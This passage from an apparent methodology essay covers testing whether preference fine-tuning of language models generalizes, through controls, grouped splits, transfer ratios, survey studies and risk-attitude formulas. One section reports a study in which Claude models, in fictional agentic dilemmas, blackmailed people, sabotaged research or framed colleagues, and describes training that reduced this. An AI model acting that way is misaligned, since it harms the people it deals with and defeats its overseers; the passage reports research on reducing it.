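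Their rewiring control preserves each protein's tendency to bind but removes the information about which proteins fit together, whereas scrambling a target removes the link between an outcome's text and its value. Both controls test whether a model can score well on familiar items without the understanding researchers hope it has learned.

Bernett and colleagues also explain how the programs could do so well on meaningless training data. In one set of human data, most proteins appeared only in binding pairs or only in non-binding pairs. They estimate that a program could classify about 86% of the test pairs correctly just from the kind of pair each protein had appeared in. Guessing on the rest would bring its accuracy to about 93%. Two simple algorithms also did well using only the network of known interactions, without the protein sequences.

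When the group then tested the programs on proteins that neither appeared in the training data nor closely resembled proteins that did, accuracy fell to chance or close to it. The drop could be smaller for language models. The protein programs had to learn mostly from the training pairs, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about apartments, parrots and carbon taxes. Because of that earlier training, fine-tuning on one outcome could affect another, but whether it does has to be tested.

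### Why error bars should resample outcomes

A test on all 2,775 neither-seen pairs covers only 75 outcomes, each of which appears in 74 pairs. If the model ranks one outcome last when the target ranks it first, it gets all 74 of those pairs wrong and its agreement drops by 2.7 percentage points.

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. At 90% agreement on 2,775 questions, it gives 0.6 points, but one misplaced outcome would move the score by almost five times that much.

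A researcher can calculate exactly how much agreement with the scrambled target varies by chance. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of the 75 withheld outcomes, and the researcher shuffles the target's ranking at random. Over many shuffles, agreement averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The formula for independent questions gives a standard deviation of 0.9 points. A researcher who used that formula might take 56% agreement as strong evidence of generalization, or of a flaw in the control, but about one shuffle in eight gives a result at least that far from 50% by chance.

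A bootstrap that resamples outcomes gives a more realistic error bar. The researcher draws 75 outcomes at random from the 75, allowing repeats, and recomputes agreement on the pairs they form, leaving out any pair of an outcome with itself. An outcome drawn twice counts twice. The researcher repeats this a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the error bar. Comparisons of agreement before and after training should use the same outcomes for both scores in each draw, because an outcome that is hard to place may lower both.

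Zhou and Ackerman took similar care when they tested whether promised outcomes improve a model's writing. In their bootstrap, they resampled whole combinations of model, task and subject instead of single comparisons. The resulting interval for the 51.2% win rate ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, about one and a half times as wide as an interval that treats their 3,865 untied comparisons as independent.

Resampling does not capture all the variation that comes from the choice of outcomes, because withholding a different 75 would also leave a different 298 for training. Park and Marcotte's human data comes in forty splits, and Li and Ilie averaged their results over all forty. Forty rounds of fine-tuning may be impractical for a language-model experiment, but five rounds, each withholding a different fifth of the outcomes, would test every outcome once.

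### What 90.6% agreement shows

Mazeika and colleagues report no score for outcomes withheld from training. The other studies named so far don't report assembly-style training with withheld outcomes either, though such a run may exist.

The rise from 73.2% to 90.6% shows that the model applied what it learned to new pairs of outcomes, unless much of it came from reversed copies of training questions or a weaker bias toward answering with one letter. Generalizing to new pairs is useful to a developer who has a fixed list of outcomes and can't collect votes on every pair.

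The published score does not show whether training changed the model's choices about any outcome outside the 373. Agreement on questions where neither outcome appeared in training could have stayed near 73% or risen to 90%. It could also have fallen, if training on some outcomes pushed choices about others in the wrong direction.

The untrained model's score is the right baseline for measuring how much of the gain carries over to new outcomes. If the researcher picks the 75 withheld outcomes at random, the untrained model should agree with the assembly on roughly 73% of their pairs, because it hasn't yet trained on any of the 373 outcomes. A rise to 82% after training would mean that about half of the gain on questions where both outcomes were seen in training had carried over.

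## Reworded outcomes and outcomes that differ only in amount

A model can still learn about the 75 outcomes withheld from training if the training set contains similar ones. Suppose "You receive a kayak" is a training outcome and "Someone gives you a kayak" is a test outcome. No training question contains the second sentence, but a model that has learned how the target ranks the first can apply the same ranking. Outcomes that differ only in amount raise a similar problem. A model that trains on "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000" already has most of the information it needs to rank "You receive $5,000".

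Mazeika and colleagues' pool of outcomes contains many near-duplicates like these. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) lists 17 that read "You receive $X to use however you want", with amounts from $1 to $100,000,000. If a researcher withholds a random fifth of the pool from training and $5,000 is among the withheld outcomes, the chance that all seven smaller amounts are also withheld is about 1 in 78,000.

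A made-up example shows how much near-duplicates could distort a score. Suppose 30 of the 75 withheld outcomes have a near-duplicate in training and 45 don't. After training, the model agrees with the target on 90% of the 435 pairs in which both outcomes have a near-duplicate, 82% of the 1,350 pairs in which only one does, and 73% of the 990 pairs in which neither does. The 73% is no better than before training. Overall agreement is 80%, and a researcher who saw only that figure would conclude that about two fifths of the gain had carried over to new outcomes, although the model had learned nothing about the 45 that were new.

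### Amounts on a single curve

Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to quantities when they studied how models trade off lives and well-being. For each good X, such as lives saved in one country, they measured the utility of several quantities N and fitted

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

where ln is the natural logarithm, a_X sets how fast utility rises, and b_X is the utility of a single unit. On this curve, every tenfold increase adds the same amount of utility.

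We can apply the curve to money in the same way. Suppose $10 has utility 0 and $500,000 has utility 3. The larger sum is 50,000 times the smaller, and ln 50,000 is 10.82.

- a = 3 / 10.82 = 0.277
- b = 0 − 0.277 × ln 10 = −0.64
- U($5,000) = 0.277 × ln 5,000 − 0.64 = 1.72

With a variance of 1 for each outcome, Thurstone's formula then predicts that the model picks $5,000 over $10 89% of the time. The model needs no new information about $5,000 to do this, and the same two numbers also determine the utilities of the other 14 amounts on the list.

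Models' utilities follow a log curve only roughly. Mazeika and colleagues report that the fit is often very good, but they dropped any good for which the curve's mean squared error exceeded 0.05. Zhou and Ackerman checked only whether utility rises with the number saved. Within a single religion, species or country, the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998, where 1 is perfect order. Utilities can be in the right order without following a log curve. For Qwen3.6 Plus, one of the models they tested, the utilities of saving one, two and 60 cockroaches were −2.49, −2.13 and −1.94. A log curve through the first and last of these values would put two cockroaches at −2.40.

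*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) provides some indirect support in the case of money. Nine chat models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose up to £12, and power curves fitted to the ratings had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. An exponent of 1 would give a straight line, while exponents closer to 0 give curves more like a logarithm. The models were rating small sums, though, and could behave differently in forced choices about large ones.

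The text-blind baseline has no utility for a withheld $5,000, but a stricter baseline could estimate one from the amount alone, using a curve fitted to the training amounts. If a fine-tuned model does no better than this on withheld amounts, its score shows only interpolation. A harder test would be to train on sums up to $10,000 and ask about millions, or to leave money out of training altogether.

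### Rewording the question is a different test

Mazeika and colleagues tested rewording, but mostly of the question rather than the outcomes. They replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?", swapped the letters A and B for colors or numbers, and changed punctuation and spacing. They also put the question after long software-engineering logs. The utilities fitted to the different versions correlated highly for both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

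Most of these checks keep the wording of the outcomes. The clear exception is translation into six other languages, which rewords the outcomes themselves. The group ran all the checks on models it had not fine-tuned, so they show that existing utilities persist when the prompt changes, but not whether training on one wording of an outcome affects choices about the same outcome worded differently. Even existing preferences can depend on the setting in which a developer uses the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with this deployment context.

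After fine-tuning a model, researchers should vary the question and the outcomes separately. They can ask a new question about the trained outcomes to test whether the effect of training depends on the prompt, and ask the old question with reworded outcomes to test whether the effect depends on the exact sentences in the training data.

### What rephrased items do to test scores

Benchmarks for language models have the same problem, because a test question may appear reworded in the training data. Yang and colleagues (2023) showed that rephrased copies raise a model's score on the copied questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) also studied what happens to scores on questions without a copy.

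They split several sets of test questions in half, fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on versions of one half, and tested it on both. The table gives accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, copied half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, copied half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
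| Reworded or rebuilt versions | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | – | 48.8% |

Without fine-tuning, the model scored 66.0% on MuSR and 46.4% on MBPP. On MuSR, new wording made almost no difference, and the half of the questions without copies gained as much as the half with them. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied questions, which looks more like memorization. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, by contrast, rewording barely helped, and the heaviest rewording lowered accuracy by more than eight points. But that result is hard to interpret because Olmo's earlier training data contained about half of the ZebraLogic test.

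Training on smaller amounts of reworded data also raised accuracy. Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 reworded MuSR problems, four for each copied question, into 9,500 ordinary examples. Compared with training on ordinary examples alone, this raised accuracy on the uncopied half of the questions by 10 to 11 points in three models. For comparison, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average gain of 10.8 points from training on three exact copies of six entire benchmarks.

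*MathConstruct* (2025), by contrast, found that 12 models scored nearly the same on original and rephrased math problems. The largest gap was 4.0 ± 3.6 points, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing 12 models. The paper presents this as a sign of little contamination. The MuSR results suggest another possibility. If what a model learns from one wording carries over fully to another, contamination would raise both scores equally.

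These experiments all use questions with right answers, so their numbers don't transfer directly to target utilities. But they show that rewording alone doesn't make a test question new. They also show that removing paraphrases has limits, since MuSR questions without any copy in training gained just as much. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts even a random split of a single benchmark as contamination.

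### Splitting by group

A grouped split keeps near-duplicates together, either all in training or all in the test. It can expose a large gap between scores on repeated texts and scores on new ones. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) studied programs that sort purchase records into categories. With a random split, about 61% of test records repeated a text from training. On California's records, the best simple program scored 56.0% on repeated texts and 31.9% on new ones, though frequently bought items may also be easier to classify. On one set of records, there was no clear difference under the random split between a program that looks up the most similar training text and a fine-tuned language model, but the language model scored 2.3 to 3.6 points higher under the three stricter splits.

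Gupta's grouped split keeps identical texts together, but catching paraphrases takes more work. The easiest first step is to compare the words that texts share. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "You receive a kayak" and "Someone gives you a kayak" share three of six words, a similarity of 0.5. "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a horse" share three of five, or 0.6, so this measure rates the sentence about the horse as more similar than the paraphrase. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), a word-overlap check likewise removed near-verbatim copies and left the paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several standard filters on duplicates they had already confirmed, and none removed more than 6.5% of them.

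Embeddings do better with paraphrases. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the texts are. But embeddings handle negation poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two sentences about research grants that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail to give a paraphrase a much higher similarity to the original sentence than a negation.

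This mistake does little harm to the split itself. A model that learns that the target favors abolishing the federal death penalty has also learned something about keeping it, so the two outcomes belong on the same side of the split. The mistake is harmful if the researcher treats everything in a group as a paraphrase and gives the negation the same target utility.

Another language model can judge whether two outcomes describe the same state of the world, opposite states, or the same thing in different amounts. Spiesberger and colleagues tested their judge on 190 human-labeled pairs. It identified at least 96% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as equivalent. It did worse when one programming problem was only part of another, missing 30.4% of such pairs in one of the two sets.

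With 373 outcomes, a researcher could have the judge compare all 69,378 pairs, but even a small error rate is a problem when linked outcomes are grouped together. If the judge wrongly linked just 0.5% of pairs at random, the roughly 347 false links would join about three quarters of the outcomes into a single group. Showing the judge only pairs that share many words or have similar embeddings is safer.

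Correct links can also chain together and put dissimilar items in the same group. A kayak resembles a canoe, a canoe resembles a rowing boat, and after a few more steps the group contains a yacht. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of hardware photographs, avoids this by choosing a center for each group and including only images close to it. This way, no test image has another image from its group in training, compared with 75% under a random split. But two similar images can still end up in different groups if each is close to a different center.

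The researcher then assigns whole groups to training or the test. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) does this with families of trick questions for AI tutors. Large groups unbalance the split. The 17 dollar amounts, for example, are either all missing from the test or make up a large part of it. Repeating the split with different groups withheld from training reduces the effect of any one assignment.

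Every similarity threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and near-duplicates can fall just below it. For example, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of old Polish texts, used a threshold of 0.8 and at first missed scans of the same newspaper issues with a similarity of about 0.75. Results at several thresholds are more informative than results at one. Getting them takes the least compute if the model is trained once and the withheld outcomes are then sorted by their similarity to the nearest training outcome. *Refnd* (2026) reports this measure for protein fragments. If agreement were 88% for outcomes with a similarity above 0.9, 80% for those between 0.7 and 0.9, and 74% for those below 0.7, most of the gain would come from near-duplicates.

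### A separate score for paraphrases

Developers want a trained preference to carry over to paraphrases. If training makes a model favor a national carbon tax, the model should also favor the policy when a user describes it as Washington charging companies for their carbon emissions. A model that changed its choices only for the original sentence would be of little use. Evaluations should therefore score paraphrases separately from new outcomes.

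To test whether the gains reach reworded outcomes, a researcher can write several rewordings of each training outcome, keep them out of training, and test the model on pairs of them. The scrambled target from the previous section makes the result easier to interpret. If the kayak outcome has been assigned the utility of an asteroid strike, the model's earlier knowledge gives it no reason to avoid "Someone gives you a kayak", so agreement with the scrambled target above 50% on the rewordings would have to come from training. With the real target, testing negated outcomes that people have voted on separately would show whether the model responds to the meaning or only to familiar words.

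### Choices along graded ladders

Near-duplicates can also differ in quality. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models' choices follow the order of quality as an outcome gets better by degrees. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' pool, leaving out those where only a number could change, such as dollar amounts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. People revised 35 of the ladders, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked whether the order was clear, passing 100 of 146.

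The researchers compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. Each combination of ladder and statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each step, and each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, a curve fails if the model chooses the fourth step 50% of the time and the better fifth step 48% of the time.

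When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of the curves stayed in order. Across the 16 model configurations, the share of curves in order ranged from 10.1%, for a model not trained as an assistant, to 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Mazeika and colleagues trained on the assembly votes, scored 95.9% on direct comparisons and 60.0% on the curves.

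Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models' values are much less coherent than *Utility Engineering* suggested. However, their main measure is very strict, because a curve fails if it reverses direction even once, however slightly. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls accounts for 93% of the variation in win rates, so the models do respond to changes in amount, and many of the failures are probably confined to small parts of the curves.

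A model can also pass this measure without responding to the amount at all. If it rejects all seven steps, its win rates are all 0% and its curve still passes. Opus 4.6's average curve is notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves show a statistically clear upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration, so part of its 80.1% probably comes from curves that never move. Differences between subjects are also uncertain. Without reasoning, models kept 68% of curves in order for life and species but only 38% for personal freedom, and these figures are based on four and three ladders, respectively.

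Zhou and Ackerman's finding of a near-perfect order for numbers saved is compatible with these results. A larger number is easier to recognize as an improvement than a subtle change in quality is. A fitted utility also pools many comparisons, which smooths out dips that appear in comparisons with any single statement.

Ajayi and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, but their ladders would suit a training experiment. A researcher could train Llama on questions about the second and sixth steps of each ladder and test it on the fourth. If its choices on the fourth step moved only partway toward the target, a near-duplicate in training would reveal less about a test outcome than the similar wording suggests. Dollar amounts would probably reveal much more, so researchers should report results for the two kinds of family separately.

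## Leaving out whole categories of outcomes

Keeping near-duplicates on the same side of a split still leaves related outcomes on both sides. "Insulin becomes free" and "More nurses work in rural hospitals" share no words, but both concern health care, so a model that has learned how the target ranks one has some information about how it ranks the other. A developer needs a harder test to check how the model handles subjects missing from the training data.

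In leave-one-category-out testing, a researcher sorts the outcomes into categories, trains a fresh copy of the model on all but one category, and tests it on the one left out. The researcher repeats this with a fresh copy each time until each category has been left out once. The results should count only pairs in which both outcomes come from the left-out category, so that the model saw neither in training.

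### The transfer ratio

Agreement on a withheld category is hard to interpret alone, because some categories are easy even for an untrained model. A transfer ratio puts the gain in proportion:

transfer ratio = gain on a category when training withholds it / gain on the same category when training includes it

In an invented example, the model agrees with the target on 73% of health questions before training. Training on everything except health raises this to 80%, and training on everything including health raises it to 91%. The gains are 7 and 18 points, so the ratio is 7 / 18 = 0.39. A ratio of 1 would mean that including the health outcomes added nothing, and a ratio of 0 would mean that training on the other categories produced no gain on health. A negative ratio would mean that training on the other categories lowered the model's agreement with the target on health.

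Both runs should use the same number of training questions and the same test outcomes. With 40 health outcomes, the researcher could test both runs on 10 and train the "included" run on the other 30. Training that run on the 10 test outcomes would probably lower the ratio, because the ratio would then reflect the difficulty of any new outcome as well as the difficulty of a new category.

The next table adds three more invented categories.

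| Category | Before training | After, category withheld | After, category included | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health policy | 73% | 80% | 91% | 0.39 |
| Money and possessions | 90% | 93% | 94% | 0.75 |
| Immigration | 62% | 60% | 88% | −0.08 |
| Environment | 70% | 84% | 90% | 0.70 |

Dividing the total gain when categories were withheld (22 points) by the total gain when they were included (68 points) gives 0.32. This figure is safer to rely on than the average of the four ratios, 0.44, which is higher mostly because of money. The model gained only 4 points on money even when it was included, so a one-point error in the withheld gain would change that ratio by 0.25.

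This experiment has a sample size of four for estimating how well training carries over to a new category, even with thousands of questions in each category. The relevant variation is between categories, and adding questions on a subject such as immigration doesn't reduce it. The usual 95% interval for the average ratio runs from −0.16 to 1.05, which covers both no transfer and complete transfer. Sixteen categories with the same spread would narrow it to about 0.24 to 0.64. Even that interval is optimistic, because the runs share most of their training data and their results aren't fully independent.

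### Who draws the categories

A heat pump subsidy could belong to environment, energy or household finances. If it is filed under a separate energy category, it stays in the training data when environment is withheld, and the ratio for environment goes up. Broader categories make the test harder, but there are fewer of them to average over. The category boundaries should be fixed before training, because a researcher who drew them after seeing the results could get almost any ratio.

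An algorithm can define the categories instead. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes an early example. The researchers trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to write statements that a small group of British participants could all accept, given each person's written opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. They deleted phrases like "should the government" from their 2,922 questions, turned each question into an embedding, and grouped the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering method. They chose 125 clusters using a score that compares each question's closeness to its own cluster with its closeness to the nearest other one. They reserved 14 of the clusters, containing 302 questions, for testing the model on unseen topics.

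Each cluster has about 23 questions, so the topics are narrow, and the training set could include topics very similar to a reserved one. The researchers also compared 1,000 random splits and kept the one in which the clusters were about equally spread out on both sides. This makes the two sets comparable, but it also avoids splits in which the reserved topics are unusual.

On both the reserved and the familiar topics, participants agreed more with statements from the full system than with those from a version that skipped the final selection step, and more with that version's statements than with those from a model that had only seen examples in its prompt. However, common ground may have been easier to find on the reserved questions, since at least one group member dissented on 37.1% of them, compared with 50.6% of the familiar ones. The model also reads the participants' opinions before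 it writes, so unlike a model given only a forced choice, it can do well on a new topic without having learned anyone's preferences about it.

### Opposed answers to survey questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how training changes a model's answers both to questions it covers and to questions it leaves out. They used OpinionQA, a set of Pew Research Center survey questions with the answers of different groups of Americans, and compared two groups at a time: Democrats and Republicans, people with and without much formal education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

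For each comparison, the researchers trained on 25 rewordings of each question in one half of the set, then tested on the original wording of every question in both halves. They call a question "covered" if its rewordings were in training and "uncovered" if they were not. Both halves come from the same surveys, and the paper doesn't describe separating them by subject, so an uncovered question about guns may have had another question about guns in training. The study therefore tests whether the gains reach new questions, which is probably an easier test than leaving out a whole category.

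The researchers varied the share of training answers that came from the first group, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways: supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

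The study uses three measures.

- The agreement score is the share of answers that match the first group, counting only answers that match one of the two groups. If a model gives the Democratic answer to 60 questions, the Republican answer to 20 and some other answer to 20, it scores 60 / 80 = 0.75. This isn't the same as agreement with a target, which would be 60%.
- The amplification score is how much further the model leans than its training data did. If 65% of the training answers were Democratic, a score of 0.75 means an amplification of 10 points. A negative score means that the model leans less than its data.
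- The flip rate applies after an attempt to change the model's mind, such as a prompt saying that most people disagree. Of the questions on which the model first sided with its preferred group, it is the share on which the model switches to the opposing group's answer.

On covered questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and training method. On uncovered questions, they leaned less than the data did in 43 of the 45, though they still favored the group that dominated it. This lean grew mainly as that group's share of the training answers rose from 50% to 70%, and increased little beyond that.

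The appendix also gives the average distance between the agreement score and an even split. Dividing the distance for categories left out of training by the distance for categories included in it gives a rough transfer ratio. The table averages over the three models.

| Groups compared | Test questions in each half | Lean on covered questions | Lean on uncovered questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
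| Party | 100 | 35.5 points | 21.2 points | 0.60 |
| Education | 78 | 34.0 points | 10.6 points | 0.31 |
| Religion | 52 | 36.3 points | 20.3 points | 0.56 |

These ratios are probably somewhat too high. The distance counts a lean in either direction, so a model with no preference would average about 4 to 6 points by chance on this many questions. This matters most for education, where chance could account for nearly half of the uncovered lean.

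Supervised fine-tuning alone gave an average amplification of 15.4 points on covered questions and −5.0 on uncovered ones. Adding DPO and then GRPO lowered these averages to 4.4 and −10.3. When the models wrote out reasoning before answering, their answers to uncovered questions also followed the training mixture less closely.

Two further differences suggest that the models learned less about uncovered questions than the agreement score alone implies. On uncovered questions, 8% to 19% of their answers matched neither group, compared with at most 2.5% on covered questions in all but one case. Their answers to uncovered questions were also usually easier to flip. For one set of Llama models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning twice, further training on 40 examples of the opposing group's answers flipped 19% of covered answers and 47% of uncovered ones. The 40 examples never came from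 the half being tested, so this training also changed answers to questions it didn't include.

### Surveys on other subjects

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested larger differences between training and test data. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from 53 Pew surveys, each with the answers of 22 groups, such as Hindus or people in the South. Given a group's name and a question, the model learns to predict the share of the group that chose each option. It is trained with the soft-label loss from the assembly experiment, extended to more than two options and shifted by a constant that doesn't affect training.

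The group tested on OpinionQA, whose 500 questions come from 14 other Pew surveys, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The score is the Wasserstein distance, and lower is better. It measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's prediction into the real result.

| Predictor | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
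|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, told the group | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Across four models, fine-tuning cut the distance by 32% to 42% compared with the best prompt, and the gains were about as large on the other institution's survey. Part of the gain probably came from learning to answer survey questions in general, since the untrained Llama barely did better than giving every answer equal probability. But the fine-tuned model also learned to use the group's name. Its predictions for a given level of education fit people with similar schooling better than people with very different schooling, even for levels it hadn't trained on. For groups missing from training, it closed 43% of the gap between the untrained model and the best possible score,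 compared with 47% for groups it had trained on.

Results by subject are less even. No training survey was mainly about guns, and Llama-2-7B improved least on that subject, by 24%. But the training data included a survey about Americans and their personal data, and two of the other models improved by only 8% and 9% on privacy and surveillance. A related survey in training evidently didn't guarantee a large gain. (The paper's figures by subject for the largest model, Llama-3-70B, are identical to 14 of its figures for demographic groups, apparently because of a copying error.) Suh and colleagues didn't train a second model with these subjects included, so the study gives no transfer ratio.

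SubPOP models predict what other people would say, whereas training toward target utilities is supposed to change what the model itself chooses. A model could become very good at predicting Republican answers on a new subject without choosing those answers when the prompt doesn't mention Republicans. The study does show that fine-tuning on a few thousand questions can help a model predict opinions on questions it hasn't seen. That ability is necessary for matching an assembly on a new category of outcomes.

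### Training on reasons

A model can score well on questions that resemble its training data and still change very little elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening when Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model works on behalf of an organization and can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

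Training on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test, in which the model behaved well, lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the model's answers also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But the group reports that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations.

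In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on it produced the same 1% rate with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model had the best overall score in the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, because leaving out the step in which Claude rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written principles brought the rate back up to 19%. Training on documents about those principles and stories about AIs that behave well also carried over, lowering the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment.

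This evidence is only loosely relevant to choices between outcomes. Kutasov and colleagues trained on long conversations and documents, and they counted misbehavior. A single disposition, such as respect for rules, can determine whether a model misbehaves in most cases, whereas a target's ranking of 373 outcomes contains far more detail. The advice data also stayed on ethical dilemmas but changed the model's role, so the result shows transfer between situations more than between subjects.

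The answer "A" shows what the target prefers but not why. To follow up on this result, a researcher could train one copy of the model on answer letters alone and another on letters followed by a short explanation of the target's reasons, then compare their transfer ratios. For a citizens' assembly, the explanations would have to come from the citizens, since another model might invent reasons that nobody held.

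### Values or a broad cue

A model could reach a high transfer ratio by learning a rule much cruder than the target's values, such as "pick what a Democrat would pick" or "pick the less drastic option". Such a rule works in many categories, so a model that learned it would pass a leave-one-category-out test without having adopted the target's values.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, show that such a cue can affect answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, written in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. Another model then rated the political lean of the fine-tuned models' answers on other subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning data moved the average 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning data moved it 0.17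 to the left, with shifts on subjects including criminal justice and the environment. Training on 100 answers about music, with country on one side and pop, indie and hip-hop on the other, had a similar effect. The same pattern appeared on forced-choice questions, which don't need another model to rate the answers.

Answers to non-political questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, so the training hadn't simply disrupted the model. The effect was smaller in a second model, Google's Gemma 3, and the researchers chose the test topics by hand. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) offers weaker support. Training a model to favor teams from the coasts or the South made its political answers less certain and sometimes shifted them, but the test had only nine questions.

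Graham and colleagues also asked the models about literal directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork or which way to stir a pot. The original model chose the "right-coded" direction 47% of the time, the one trained on right-wing economics 54%, and the one trained on left-wing economics 42%. Economic values give no reason to prefer either direction, and the shift didn't extend to east and west, which suggests an association with the words "left" and "right". At least some of the spread between categories can therefore come from shallow associations like this one.

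The same explanation could account for much of the transfer in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Because they kept only questions that divide the two groups, a model that had learned only to "answer like a Democrat" would have gotten a perfect score on every uncovered party question. The ratio was also much lower for education, which is a less familiar label for a set of opinions, although the two education groups may just disagree less consistently. A broad cue could also explain why the model trained on assembly votes moved on the policy map. Even Graham and colleagues' "balanced" economics answers shifted GPT-4.1 to the right.

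Values and cues overlap. Training on other categories can help with health policy only if something connects them, and that connection will look like a cue. The important question is how much of the target's ranking it captures. A model can use a party cue to predict whether the target prefers a public health insurance plan to a tax cut for private insurers, but not whether the target prefers the public plan to free insulin.

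Researchers can therefore score pairs that cross party lines separately from pairs that don't. In the invented health example, agreement rose from 73% to 80%. If half of the pairs cross party lines, agreement could have risen from 73% to 87% on those and stayed at 73% on the rest. The transfer ratio would still be 0.39, but the model would have learned nothing about how the target ranks policies from the same side.

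Another check is to compare the fine-tuned model with a baseline that uses only the cue. The researcher has people or another model rate every outcome from left to right, uses the training categories to estimate how strongly the target favors each part of that scale, and predicts the withheld category from the ratings alone. The researcher can do the same with ratings of how drastic each outcome is. If the fine-tuned model does no better than these predictions, the test gives no evidence that it learned more than the cue. The most informative pairs are those where the target goes against the cue, as when an otherwise left-leaning assembly backs a conservative health policy. A model that follows only the left-right cue should get these pairs wrong, and more training on other categories should make it do worse on them.

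## Training toward a risk attitude given by a formula

To test a model on a withheld category, a researcher has to know how the target ranks the options in that category. With a citizens' assembly, that takes new votes, and votes from small panels are noisy. Gambles are simpler when the target is a formula. Each option is a list of amounts with their probabilities, and the formula assigns a number to any such list, so the researcher can compute the right answer to any new question. The researcher can also easily change one feature of the test at a time, such as the numbers, the question format, the size of the stakes or the thing at stake.

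### Expected utility

Expected utility theory gives each amount x a utility u(x). A gamble is worth the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The agent picks the option with the highest EU, and the shape of u sets its attitude to risk. If u is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral and picks whichever option pays most on average. If u flattens out, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse and will accept a somewhat lower average payout for more certainty.

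One widely used risk-averse formula is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

u(x) = −exp(−αx)

A larger α means more caution. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. For CARA, it is −(1/α) ln(M), where M is the average of exp(−αx) over the possible results x.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a guaranteed $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. With α = 0.01, exp(−αx) is 0.368 for the $100 and 1 for nothing, so M is 0.684. The coin flip's certainty equivalent is −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38, so the agent takes the $40. With a small enough α, the agent would choose the coin flip.

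| α | Certainty equivalent of the coin flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $48.75 | Coin flip |
| 0.005 | $43.81 | Coin flip |
| 0.01 | $37.99 | Guaranteed $40 |
| 0.1 | $6.93 | Guaranteed $40 |

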